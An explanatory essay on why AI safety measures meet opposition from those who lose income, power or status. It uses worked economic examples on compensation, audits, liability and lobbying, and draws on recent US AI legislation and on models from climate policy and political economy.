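# Opposition to AI safety measures that shift power: how to anticipate it and what to do about it

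## Why measures that benefit most people can be stopped by those who lose

In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI platform to warn users that its output may be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, but trade groups for some of the largest technology firms, including OpenAI and Meta, had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

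The New York bill is a modest example of an AI safety measure, meaning any law, agreement, company rule or technical control meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI platform produced false allegations of sexual harassment against several state lawmakers, including the two sponsors. Such measures often start a distributional conflict, which is a dispute over who gains and who loses from a policy rather than over whether it helps people overall. A measure can help most people and still take income, power or status from a few firms, workers or governments, and those few can sometimes stop it.

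A loss of income is the easiest to see. The US government limits which AI chips Nvidia may sell in China, and each limit reduces the company's sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A year later, members of both parties in Congress were pushing for stricter controls, and one of the bills in circulation would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

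Power here means the authority to decide. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. The blocking power would take a decision away from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The override, which lawyers call preemption, would take decisions away from the states. State politicians have resisted that kind of loss before. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House draft. To protect their jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders in Congress lobbied in November against a special House panel on AI.

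A measure can lower people's status, meaning their standing in the eyes of others, without costing them any money. President Trump has encouraged the AI companies to police themselves, which treats their chief executives as people the public can trust with the job. But Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December 2026 that Nvidia is an example of how technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, and that Congress therefore has an obligation to legislate, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If Congress passed a law for that reason, it would be publicly judging the executives as well as regulating their companies.

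### The compensation test

It is puzzling that losers can stop a measure whose gains exceed its losses, because the winners could compensate them in full and still come out ahead, giving everyone a reason to agree. Economists use this idea in the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which a change passes if such compensation is possible. The test could be applied to a hypothetical rule that makes three frontier developers check their models for hacking ability before release.

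- Gains: 10 million people × $50 of expected harm avoided = $500 million
- Losses: 3 developers × $100 million in costs and delay = $300 million

The rule's benefits exceed its costs by $200 million. A levy of $35 per person would raise $350 million to compensate the developers. With both the rule and the levy, the developers would be better off by $50 million in total, and each member of the public would be better off by $15.

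The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do, so a rule can pass it and still leave three developers $100 million poorer each. Without compensation, each developer has a reason to spend up to $100 million to stop the rule, while no member of the public has a reason to spend more than $50 to support it. Political scientists call this pattern concentrated costs and diffuse benefits.

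People who stand to lose a lot individually tend to organise more than people who each gain a little, which helps to explain why a large majority in the polls does not translate into law. In a September 2026 survey by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Yet in early December, with Democrats about to take over both chambers of Congress, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. The poll question was broad, though, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast need not favour any particular rule. The pattern also has exceptions. Irreplaceable, a group whose supporters have no more at stake individually than anyone else, has just started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development.

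### Why the payment often fails

Compensation could turn opponents into supporters, but one obstacle to offering it is the cost of raising the money. The government has to spend money collecting the levy, and a tax discourages some of the activity it falls on. In the example, the deal fails if the public has to give up more than about $1.67 for each dollar the developers receive, because the $300 million payment would then cost the public more than its entire $500 million gain.

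*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a related trade-off in a mathematical model of an AI provider and the firms that pay for access to its system. Audits and fines raise investment in safety without extra public money, but they cut profits and may slow AI adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them.

Compensation can take forms other than cash. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed protecting developers from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models, if the developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. The government would not have to pay for this protection, but part of the cost would fall on people injured by such misuse, who could no longer recover damages from the developer.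 Losses of power are harder to price, since it is not obvious how much money would compensate a state legislature for losing the right to write AI law.

Those who gain from a measure also have to know whom to compensate, and how much. Developers know their own compliance costs better than officials do, and the prospect of compensation gives them a reason to overstate those costs. The loss may also fall on someone the law does not name. Economists use the word incidence for where the costs and benefits of a measure finally fall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews a study by Frey and Presidente, who found that the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent without reducing their sales, and that the burden fell disproportionately on smaller firms. A scheme that compensated only the big platforms would have missed many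 of the losers.

The people who gain are even harder to identify. Nobody can tell which users a cyberattack would have hit if a safety rule had not prevented it, so those users can't be charged for the benefit. The same review argues that firms lobby against the costs of the European law, which appear in their accounts, while the privacy benefits appear in no accounts and attract no such lobbying.

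Political bargains are also hard to enforce. The Coase theorem holds that when rights are clear and transaction costs are low, private parties will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. A political version would hold that, without transaction costs, parties will agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is distributed. Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that the political version fails because courts can enforce private contracts, but nothing comparable can enforce bargains on the state. Whoever controls the government can rewrite a bargain that an earlier government made. Those who hold power therefore cannot bind themselves to leave other people's gains alone, and if they give up power in return for continuing payments, the new holders cannot bind themselves to keep paying.

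A deal to compensate the losers can fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it holds more power. Suppose a testing rule would cost a developer $100 million, and Congress offers it $12 million a year for ten years, or $120 million in total, to accept the rule. The developer should take the money if it trusts the promise. But if it expects the next Congress to stop the payments after two years, it counts on only $24 million and fights the rule.

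The terms of a deal can change quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, contained a clause that would bar states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting duties. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that within a month of the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Congress had not passed the bill, so nobody broke a promise, but a company willing to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones could see how little the offer was worth once the majority changed.

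A laboratory experiment gives some support to Acemoglu's diagnosis. *The Political Coase Theorem* varied how far players could commit themselves and found that groups did better when players could commit more. This held even when only some players could commit more, and even when committing required a transfer of political power. The experiment isolates the effect of commitment well, but it doesn't show how much of the failure in a real legislature comes from weak promises and how much from the other two obstacles.

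### Veto players and free riders

Uncompensated losers still need a way to stop the measure, and they usually look for a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Hochul was a veto player in this sense. The New York legislature could override her veto with two-thirds of each house, and it had passed the bill almost unanimously, but Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, spoke afterwards of seeking a compromise with her in the next session.

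The party that objects to a measure is often not the one with the power to block it. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. The White House, which has no vote in the Utah legislature, had written to the Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The three developers in the invented example similarly need to persuade only one governor or one chamber, not ten million people.

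In a collective action problem, by contrast, everyone in a group would gain if all of them acted, yet each does better by leaving the work to the others. Suppose that two developers can each spend $10 million on a safety research project of their own, and that each project is worth $8 million to each developer. If both pay, each receives $16 million of value for $10 million, a net gain of $6 million. If only one pays, it loses $2 million and the other gains $8 million. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both forgo the $6 million. This is free-riding, and the usual remedy is an agreement that binds both sides. The ten million beneficiaries of the testing rule face the same problem in lobbying, since each would rather somebody else wrote to the governor.

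Free-riding and distributional conflict are two explanations for why governments fail to act on a danger that most people want reduced, and scholars of climate policy have argued at length over which is right. The standard model treats climate change as a collective action problem in which each country prefers that the others pay for cutting emissions. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) tested that model against quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and judged the evidence for it weak relative to its influence. They reasoned that if free-riding governed climate politics, governments would match one another's policies and would do little until a formal agreement restrained free riders. They found neither pattern, and concluded that conflict between the winners and losers from climate policy, much of it inside countries, explains the politics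 better.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute this reading of collective action theory, and the textbook model partly supports them. In that model, a country cuts its emissions until a further cut would cost more than it is worth to that country. It may well act alone and still cut far less than would be best for the world. It may also cut less when other countries cut more, rather than matching them. So a government that acts without a treaty does not refute the free-riding account. Aklin and Mildenberger's argument about domestic politics seems to hold up better. A treaty that ended free-riding among countries would still leave the owners of coal mines worse off, and they would still have a reason to fight it.

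The free-riding account predicts that governments and AI developers resist safety measures because they fear that rivals will not adopt them, and that this resistance falls once a rule binds everyone and each can check that the others comply. The distributional account predicts that particular parties will resist even a rule that binds everyone. Nvidia, for example, would lose its Chinese sales under an export ban even if every chip-making country adopted it. The distributional account also predicts that policy will shift when the government changes hands, whatever rivals abroad are doing.

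The American record shows traces of both free-riding and distributional conflict. Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition, which fits the free-riding account, and also as an engine of the American stock market, which concerns who would lose money. California enacted a law on catastrophic AI risks in September 2025, although no treaty or federal statute bound competitors elsewhere to similar duties. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology firms weakened the law. That looks more like a distributional fight than a state waiting for others to reciprocate, though a collective action model also allows for some action by a single state. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an opponent's objection would disappear if every rival had to obey the same rule.

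### Opposition on principle and doubt about the risk

None of this shows that people who lose from a measure oppose it because they lose. Hochul said she vetoed the New York bill because it applied to all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic content that nobody takes as fact, and so might violate free-speech protections. Her veto followed the lobbying, but that doesn't show the lobbying caused it. The bill would also have cost some of the firms little. ChatGPT already shows the kind of warning the bill required, so OpenAI had little income at stake in the notice itself. It may have feared the precedent or believed the constitutional argument.

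Some opponents object to the kind of institution that a measure would create. In 2024 Dean Ball, whose later proposal for private oversight appears above, wrote against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have set up a state office to oversee the largest AI models. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he assumes that AI will eventually threaten the incomes of well-connected professions and that regulators respond to political pressure. He imagines an office with few catastrophes to deal with and a budget to defend. Parents begin to replace public schools with AI tutors, teachers' unions complain to legislators, and the legislators turn to the one agency that already regulates the models. In this scenario, an office created to prevent disasters gradually comes to protect incumbents.

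Ball worries that regulation would come to serve the AI industry's opponents, whereas the usual worry about regulatory capture is that it comes to serve the industry itself. A reader of his essay reasonably objected that a minimal regulator now might prevent a worse one after a scandal. A person could hold either view without owning shares in an AI company.

People can be just as sincere in doubting the danger, and their doubt affects whether they think a measure's benefits exceed its losses. The invented testing rule passes the compensation test because each person avoids $50 of expected harm. Someone who thinks the harm is half as likely would put the total gain at $250 million, less than the $300 million loss, and would see no surplus to share with the losers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists into chains of cause and effect. It finds that,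 on how the economic gains from AI will spread, the two sides largely agree that distribution and institutions matter, but disagree about how tractable the problems are and whether the harms correct themselves. Two people with identical interests can disagree about those questions, and offering money to the one who doubts the danger does not address the doubt.

Anticipating opposition to a measure starts with finding everyone who loses from it, including those its text never mentions, and then judging which of them will fight, since many losers never do. How similar opponents have fought before affects the choice of response, such as compensation, an exemption, a delay or a broader coalition. A measure that passes also needs protection against later repeal or neglect. After considering all of this, one can try to forecast whether a particular measure will survive.

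## Working out who gains and who loses from a measure

The first step is to set a baseline by describing what would happen without the measure. A federal duty to commission safety tests adds to developers' costs if the alternative is no law, but it may save them money if the alternative is a different testing duty in each of twenty states. The baseline should also include what companies already do. If a company already spends $15 million a year on outside testing, a duty that costs $20 million a year to meet adds only $5 million to its spending.

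The analyst next lists the affected groups. The law names some of them, and the others can be found by tracing the money to suppliers, customers, rivals and investors. The analyst then estimates how each group's income, power and status would change from the baseline and marks the uncertain estimates, most clearly those where a detail of the rule could decide whether the group gains or loses.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. The scores help compare what bills aim to do, but two bills with the same safety score could still put their costs on entirely different companies. Carvão, Adler and colleagues also caution that commercial language models give policy scores that vary with the prompt and the model, so a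 chatbot's list of winners and losers may be unreliable too.

### A table of gains and losses

The table below gives a first guess, based on judgement rather than measurement, at who would gain and lose from seven kinds of measure, compared with having no similar rule. A plus or minus sign means a gain or loss of income, ± means the direction is uncertain, and 0 means little change. P+ and P− mean a gain or loss of power. "Followers" are companies that train large models, keep them private and lag behind the leaders. "Open-weight developers" publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify them.

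| Measure | Leading developers | Followers | Start-ups | Open-weight developers | Chipmakers | Investors | Auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | − | ± | − | 0 | 0 | ± | 0 | P+ |
| Independent audit | ± | − | − | − | 0 | ± | + | P+ |
| Licensing | ±, P− | −, P− | −, P− | −, P− | 0 | ± | + | P+ |
| Liability | − | − | ± | − | 0 | − | + | 0 |
| Limits on open-weight release | + | + | − | −, P− | ± | ± | 0 | P+ |
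| Computing limits | ±, P− | ±, P− | 0 | ±, P− | − | − | + | P+ |
| Slowdown | ±, P− | ±, P− | ± | ±, P− | − | − | + | P+ |

Disclosure takes staff time at every developer, but developers that are behind can also learn from what the leaders publish. Open-weight developers have less left to disclose. Audits bring auditors fees, but most of each fee covers the auditor's own costs, so auditors gain less than developers pay. Investors bear some of the cost of both measures and get better information about the risks they are taking.

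A licence takes power from developers, because an agency can refuse to let them release a model. It can also protect licensed companies from unlicensed newcomers. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, was sceptical of giving large developers "golden ticket" licences. A licence may also raise its holder's status. The table omits status because it depends so much on how officials present a measure.

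Liability makes developers pay damages after their models cause harm. Open-weight developers are badly exposed, because they cannot withdraw a model that others have copied. A start-up with few assets would go bankrupt before paying a very large judgment, so it may have less to lose than a rich competitor. It may also struggle to buy insurance. Outside testers would probably gain business from developers who want test results to defend themselves in court. Regulators gain little, because judges and juries decide the cases.

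Limits on open-weight release remove a free alternative to the models that leaders and followers sell. Start-ups that build on free models would have to pay for access. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips to customers who run open models themselves and more to the companies that host the replacements.

A limit on the computing power that developers may use for training cuts demand for chips and lowers the value of data centres that investors financed for larger training runs. Leading developers can no longer extend their lead by outspending competitors, but they may gain if they trained their best models before the limit took effect. OpenAI's researchers had suggested restrictions on large amounts of computing power. Vipra and Korinek (2023) observed in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that established companies would find such rules easier to comply with, whatever the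 motive for proposing them.

A slowdown affects leaders and followers differently, and its design determines which of them does better. Take a follower six months behind the leader:

- A rule that forbids anyone to train a model stronger than the leader's current one lets the follower catch up in six months, and the leader's advantage disappears.
- A rule that stops all training at once keeps the follower behind for as long as the rule lasts.
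- A rule that halves everyone's pace turns the six-month gap into twelve months, so the leader sells the better model for longer.

Under each version, the leader gives up some future sales and saves some training costs, so it could oppose even a slowdown that protects its lead. Start-ups' products built on today's models would stay useful for longer, but start-ups would also wait longer for improvements in those models.

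### An invented example: a $20 million audit

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for an independent audit that costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 billion, 2 per cent for a firm with $1 billion, and 40 per cent for a firm with $50 million. The smallest firm would probably have to close or stop training models.

A revenue threshold changes this list. If the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, the smallest firm pays nothing and may even gain customers from rivals that do pay. The $1 billion firm now loses the most relative to its size. Auditors collect $40 million from the three firms instead of $60 million. A firm with $490 million in revenue is exempt today but may worry about crossing the threshold. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs another $100 million of sales to pay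 for the audit.

An audit can also delay a release. Assume that each firm releases one model a year, that the new model adds profit over a year equal to 10 per cent of the firm's annual revenue, and that the firm never recovers the sales it loses during the delay.

| Annual revenue | Audit fee | Profit lost in a 30-day delay | Fee and delay as share of revenue | Delay that costs as much as the fee |
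|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $20 million | $411 million | 0.9% | 1.5 days |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $8.2 million | 2.8% | 73 days |
| $50 million | $20 million | $0.4 million | 40.8% | 4 years |

Every firm pays the same fee in dollars, but the delay costs each firm the same share of its revenue. So the largest firm has reason to care about how quickly the auditors work and hardly any reason to care about what they charge, while the reverse is true for the smallest firm. The figures in the delay column are also less certain, because the loss shrinks if customers just buy later and grows if they sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

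### Raising rivals' costs

The largest firm might gain overall if the audit caused no delay. Suppose the $1 billion firm raises its prices to cover the fee, and customers who spend $50 million a year move to the largest firm, which keeps half of that as profit. The largest firm then gains $25 million and pays $20 million for the audit. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for cases like this, where a company benefits from a rule that costs it money because the rule hurts its competitors more.

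Vipra and Korinek give a reason to expect the effect in AI. Training a leading model is expensive but serving one more user costs very little, so the market already favours a few large producers. Compliance costs are also largely fixed, which adds to the advantage of size. Vipra and Korinek expected stiffer competition among models behind the frontier. Firms selling those models would find it harder to raise prices, and 2 per cent of revenue could be a large part of their profit.

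However, the advantage depends on the details. A 30-day delay turns the largest firm's $5 million gain into a loss of about $406 million, unless the delay also holds back its rivals enough to make up for it. A large company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule benefits it commercially. To judge that, one would need to know what the rule costs each competitor.

### When the cost falls on somebody else

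A company regulated by a law can often shift the cost to others by raising prices, paying suppliers less or doing less of the work itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a model of two companies, one that develops a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law.

The developer first chooses how much to invest in the system's safety and performance. The specialist can then add to both but cannot reduce either. Customers pay more for a safer and better-performing product, and the two companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. If either company refuses to take part, neither earns anything.

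In the simplest version only safety matters. Write *a* for the safety level that the developer reaches and *b* for the level of the finished product. With an equal revenue split and every cost and revenue parameter set to 1, the payoffs are:

- Developer: ½*b* − *a*²
- Specialist: ½*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, the developer takes safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. This seemingly harmless rule, set below the product's current level, lets the developer stop investing in safety altogether, because the developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. The specialist then makes the whole safety investment and stops at 0.49, because going further would cost it more than it earns. It stays in business only because it still makes a tiny profit.

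| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0.000 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues call the result in the second row backfiring, because final safety is lower than with no rule. The drop in safety is small, but the specialist loses about 97 per cent of its payoff and the developer gains. They proved that some weak rule on specialists backfires whenever costs rise quadratically, as they do here, and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule is "weak" if its minimum is no higher than the safety level the product would have reached anyway, so an analyst who fixes that baseline first can spot one.

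The last row shows a second reason why a company might want regulation, besides raising rivals' costs. Both companies do better when a rule applies to both than when there is no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its share. Without the rule, a promise by the specialist to invest more would not be credible, because it would earn more by breaking the promise. But the developer does even better if only the specialist faces the high minimum. This is consistent with Vipra and Korinek's report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the companies that use general-purpose models instead of those that supply them.

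The model is more useful for identifying who might bear a cost than for estimating its size. It has one developer and one specialist, and it assumes that nobody breaks the rule. A specialist that could switch to another developer, or renegotiate the revenue split, might recover some of its loss. When Laufer and colleagues let the two companies bargain over the split, weak rules still backfired in their simulations. They did not model competition among several developers or specialists.

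### Companies that can adapt and companies that cannot

Colgan, Green and Hale's *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* explains climate politics through changes in the value of what people own, including their skills. Climate policy lowers the value of oil fields and coal plants, while climate change lowers the value of coastal property and fisheries. How much a loss hurts an owner depends partly on how easily the owner can move into something else. A financial firm can sell its oil shares quickly, but Saudi Arabia can't leave the oil business without a major loss, and a coal miner who retrains may have to accept lower pay.

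"Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change" uses the term "existential politics" only for cases where a policy could wipe out something of central importance to its owner. An invented AI case shows the distinction. A ban on open-weight release costs each of two companies $100 million. The first is worth $1 billion, so it loses a tenth of its value, and it can offer its model as a paid online service instead. The second is worth $110 million, so it loses nearly all of its value. Its whole business is adapting published models for customers who run them on their own machines.

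Computing limits divide owners in a similar way. A data centre built for training may still earn money by running finished models, so it loses only part of its value. A company that has borrowed heavily on the expectation of ever larger training runs may not survive the same limit. Selling the asset doesn't remove the conflict. Colgan and colleagues point out that the owner of a coal mine may find a buyer at full price, but the buyer then has the same reason to resist climate policy.

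Owners can also change sides. Some carmakers that used to resist climate policies came to support them once they hoped to profit from electric vehicles. An AI developer that has already built a large testing department might come to favour testing rules for the same reason. The theory rests more on illustrations than on statistical tests, and its proponents treat assets as only a first approximation of who will support a policy. They note that Norway is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy.

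### Common errors

Treating "industry" as a single group is a common error. Mehlman and Perault described a split in 2024 between those who thought new rules would protect the public and those who thought they would protect established companies from competition. The sceptics included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds AI start-ups, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration and had rarely agreed with the firm on technology policy. They expected that larger companies might work with safety groups for stricter rules. But trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta later fought New York's bill on accuracy warnings, so size alone doesn't determine a company's interest.

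A single company can also belong in several columns of the table. Google trains leading models, designs its own AI chips and has invested in Anthropic, a rival developer. A computing limit could hurt it as a chip designer but help it as a developer with an existing lead, so only the combined effect is a good guide to its interest.

Another error is to count compliance costs and leave out control over a developer's decisions. A licence that costs $1 million a year can be a greater threat to a developer than an audit that costs $20 million, because the licensing agency could block a model that would have earned billions, while an auditor that only publishes its findings could not.

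An analyst who counts only compliance costs can also miss changes in the value of assets. Jessica Green, one of the three scholars behind the asset theory, makes this criticism of climate policy in her later book, *Existential Politics*. According to Champatsingh's (2025) summary, she argues that governments spent three decades measuring, reporting and trading emissions while ignoring how their policies would revalue assets. An analyst would repeat the mistake by adding up the staff hours that a computing limit requires but leaving out its effect on the price of a half-built data centre.

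## Judging which losers will fight

A measure usually has many more losers than opponents. Fighting a law takes money, staff time and political goodwill, and many losers have better uses for all of these. As a rough rule, a loser has reason to fight when:

loss × change in probability > cost of fighting

Suppose a testing rule has a 60 per cent chance of passing and would cost a firm $100 million. A lobbying campaign that cuts the chance to 50 per cent saves the firm $10 million on average, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for the campaign.

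A big loss is therefore not enough to make someone fight. A firm that stands to lose $1 billion has little reason to lobby against a bill that will almost certainly fail anyway. But a firm that stands to lose only $20 million may fight hard if it has a good relationship with the governor, because raising the chance of a veto by 30 percentage points would be worth $6 million, and a few meetings cost far less.

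### Few large losers and many small winners

A hypothetical rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people and cost five firms $100 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $500 million. In this example, the first $5 million spent against the rule cuts its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and further spending achieves less.

| Spending | Cut in the chance of passing | Worth to one firm | Worth to all five firms |
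|---|---|---|---|
| First $5 million | 10 points | $10 million | $50 million |
| Second $5 million | 4 points | $4 million | $20 million |
| Third $5 million | 0.5 points | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

A firm acting alone would stop after the first $5 million, because the next $5 million would save it only $4 million. If the five firms split the cost through a trade association, they would spend $10 million, or $2 million each.

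For one of the people who would gain $10, writing to a legislator might take $5 worth of her time, so the letter would have to raise the rule's chance of passing by 50 percentage points to be worth writing. If it raises the chance by one in a million, it is worth a thousandth of a cent to her. The 100 million people together could outspend the firms two to one by giving 20 cents each, but each of them does better by letting the others pay.

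In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless somebody forces them to or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing. He was disputing the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it.

In small groups, by contrast, Olson expected members to make some voluntary effort, but usually less than would be best for the group, as with the firm that stops at $5 million. He also noticed that the smaller members tend to exploit the largest one. Suppose that one firm would lose $300 million and the other four $50 million each, for the same total of $500 million. The first $5 million of lobbying is now worth $30 million to the largest firm and the second $5 million is worth $12 million, so that firm pays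 for both and the other four pay nothing. The campaign is twice as big as the one a single firm would have paid for when the losses were equal. An analyst should therefore look for the largest single loser as well as add up the losses.

Losses that look scattered may also add up to a large loss for one owner. If a rule costs each of 200 start-ups $2 million, no start-up has much reason to hire a lobbyist. But a venture capital fund that owns a fifth of each of them would lose $80 million, nearly as much as one of the five firms in the example.

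Losers who already have an organisation can fight more easily. Olson thought that large lobbying organisations gain their members and power as a by-product of their other activities. A professional association that attracts doctors with journals and insurance, for example, can lobby on medical AI without recruiting anyone. A standing lobbying office has a similar advantage when there are many bills to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites a tracker that listed more than 150 federal AI bills in the 2023–2025 Congress. A citizen who wanted to keep up would have had to read them all, whereas an office with a budget of $3 million for those two years could have tracked 150 bills for $20,000 each.

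The main gap in the theory is altruism. Olson thought it was usually unimportant where economic interests are at stake, and he conceded that his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic organisations. In the example, raising the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points is worth $1 to a self-interested beneficiary. A donor who cares about each of the 100 million beneficiaries as much as about herself would value the same change at $100 million. A few rich donors like her could match the five firms, so an analyst who counts only self-interested supporters may overestimate how one-sided the contest will be.

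### How the gains affect the fight

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulatory politics into four types, according to whether people perceive a policy's costs and benefits as concentrated or widely spread. The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

| | Concentrated benefits | Widely spread benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: limits on open-weight release, which pit companies that sell access to their models against companies that publish them | Entrepreneurial politics: safety tests that a few developers pay for |
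| Widely spread costs | Client politics: a licence that shields existing developers from competition, while users pay slightly more | Majoritarian politics: a public testing institute that taxpayers fund |

In interest-group politics, both sides are organised, so the losers can expect organised opponents. In client politics, the losers hardly notice their loss and seldom fight. In majoritarian politics, no small group has a special reason to organise, and the outcome depends more on general opinion.

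Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest kind for a measure's supporters, because only the losers are organised. Such a measure tends to need a politician or campaigner to take it up and use a scandal to get the public's attention. New York's bill on accuracy warnings roughly fits this description, because two of its sponsors were targets of the false allegations that prompted it.

Many AI safety measures look like entrepreneurial politics, but Dickinson thinks that laws written for a particular technology tend to drift towards client politics. He argues that badly designed restrictions benefit established companies and spread the costs over everyone else, so the largest technology companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to general law on fraud, contracts and negligence. If he is right, the analyst should expect the biggest developers to bargain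 over the details of a rule, and the worst-hit losers to be small firms and users who take no part in the debate. Whether his account fits a particular measure depends on who bears its costs. It fits a quick audit with a fixed fee, but an audit that delays releases would give the largest firm a reason to fight.

Losers also rarely face a choice between the whole measure and nothing. In the 1970s the economist Sam Peltzman modelled an official who wants political support and can get it from both sides. The official keeps tightening a rule until further tightening would lose as much support as it gained. Suppose the official is choosing how many weeks of testing to require:

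- The first week wins 60,000 votes and loses 10,000.
- The second week wins 40,000 votes and loses 30,000.
- The third week wins 20,000 votes and loses 50,000.

The official stops at two weeks, although the developers wanted none and the safety campaigners may have wanted four. An analyst should therefore work out each party's loss under the version likely to pass, which is often milder than the one first introduced. A company that condemns the first draft may stop objecting after an amendment.

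Gary Becker, another economist, modeled politics as a contest between groups that all apply pressure. A policy's deadweight cost is the value it destroys rather than moves from one group to another. As that cost rises in Becker's model, the people who pay for the policy push harder against it and the people who benefit push less hard for it. A safety measure's design can therefore affect how hard firms fight it. If faster testing cut each firm's loss under the invented rule from $100 million to $40 million and the public's benefit stayed the same, the first $5 million of lobbying would be worth only $4 million to a single firm. No firm would then fight alone, although the five together would still gain from a joint campaign.

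For AI, these theories suggest that the most likely opponents are a few large developers, chipmakers and investors, and that most users will stay silent. The theories work best when the parties know how a measure would affect them. A start-up that sells software to hospitals, for example, may not know whether a requirement to commission audits would bankrupt it or win it customers from less careful rivals.

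### Losers who do not know that they would win

Economists use the term individual-specific uncertainty for cases where people know how many of them will win and lose from a reform but not which group they will be in. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that it can defeat a reform that most people would be glad to have. They had trade liberalisation in mind. In their example, an economy has a sector that will grow after the reform and a sector that will shrink, and some people can move from the shrinking sector to the growing one. With 100 people, the figures are:

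| Group | People | Change in income for each |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the growing sector | 40 | +0.2 |
| Start in the shrinking sector and move successfully | 20 | +0.2 |
| Start in the shrinking sector and lose | 40 | −0.2 |

Sixty people gain and 40 lose, and total income rises by 4, or 0.04 per person. If everybody knew which group they were in, the reform would pass 60 to 40.

But nobody in the shrinking sector knows who will move successfully. Each of its 60 members has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2:

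⅓ × 0.2 − ⅔ × 0.2 = −0.067

All 60 expect to lose on average, so they vote no and the reform fails 60 to 40. This happens even though everyone is rational, nobody is especially afraid of risk, and everyone knows that a majority would support the reform once it was in place.

In a fuller version of the model, the uncertainty is about the cost of changing jobs. A worker has to pay for general retraining before she learns how much the move will cost her personally. An AI company may be in a similar position if it has to hire a testing team before it learns how much work its models need to pass an audit.

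### Why the bias favours the status quo

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass when it will hurt most people. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 people out of 100 start in the growing sector and 90 in the shrinking one. After the reform, 30 people gain 0.3 each and 70 lose 0.067 each. Twenty of the winners come from the shrinking sector, but nobody there knows in advance who they will be, so each person in that sector has an expected gain of about 0.015. All 100 people therefore vote for the reform, including the 70 who will lose from it.

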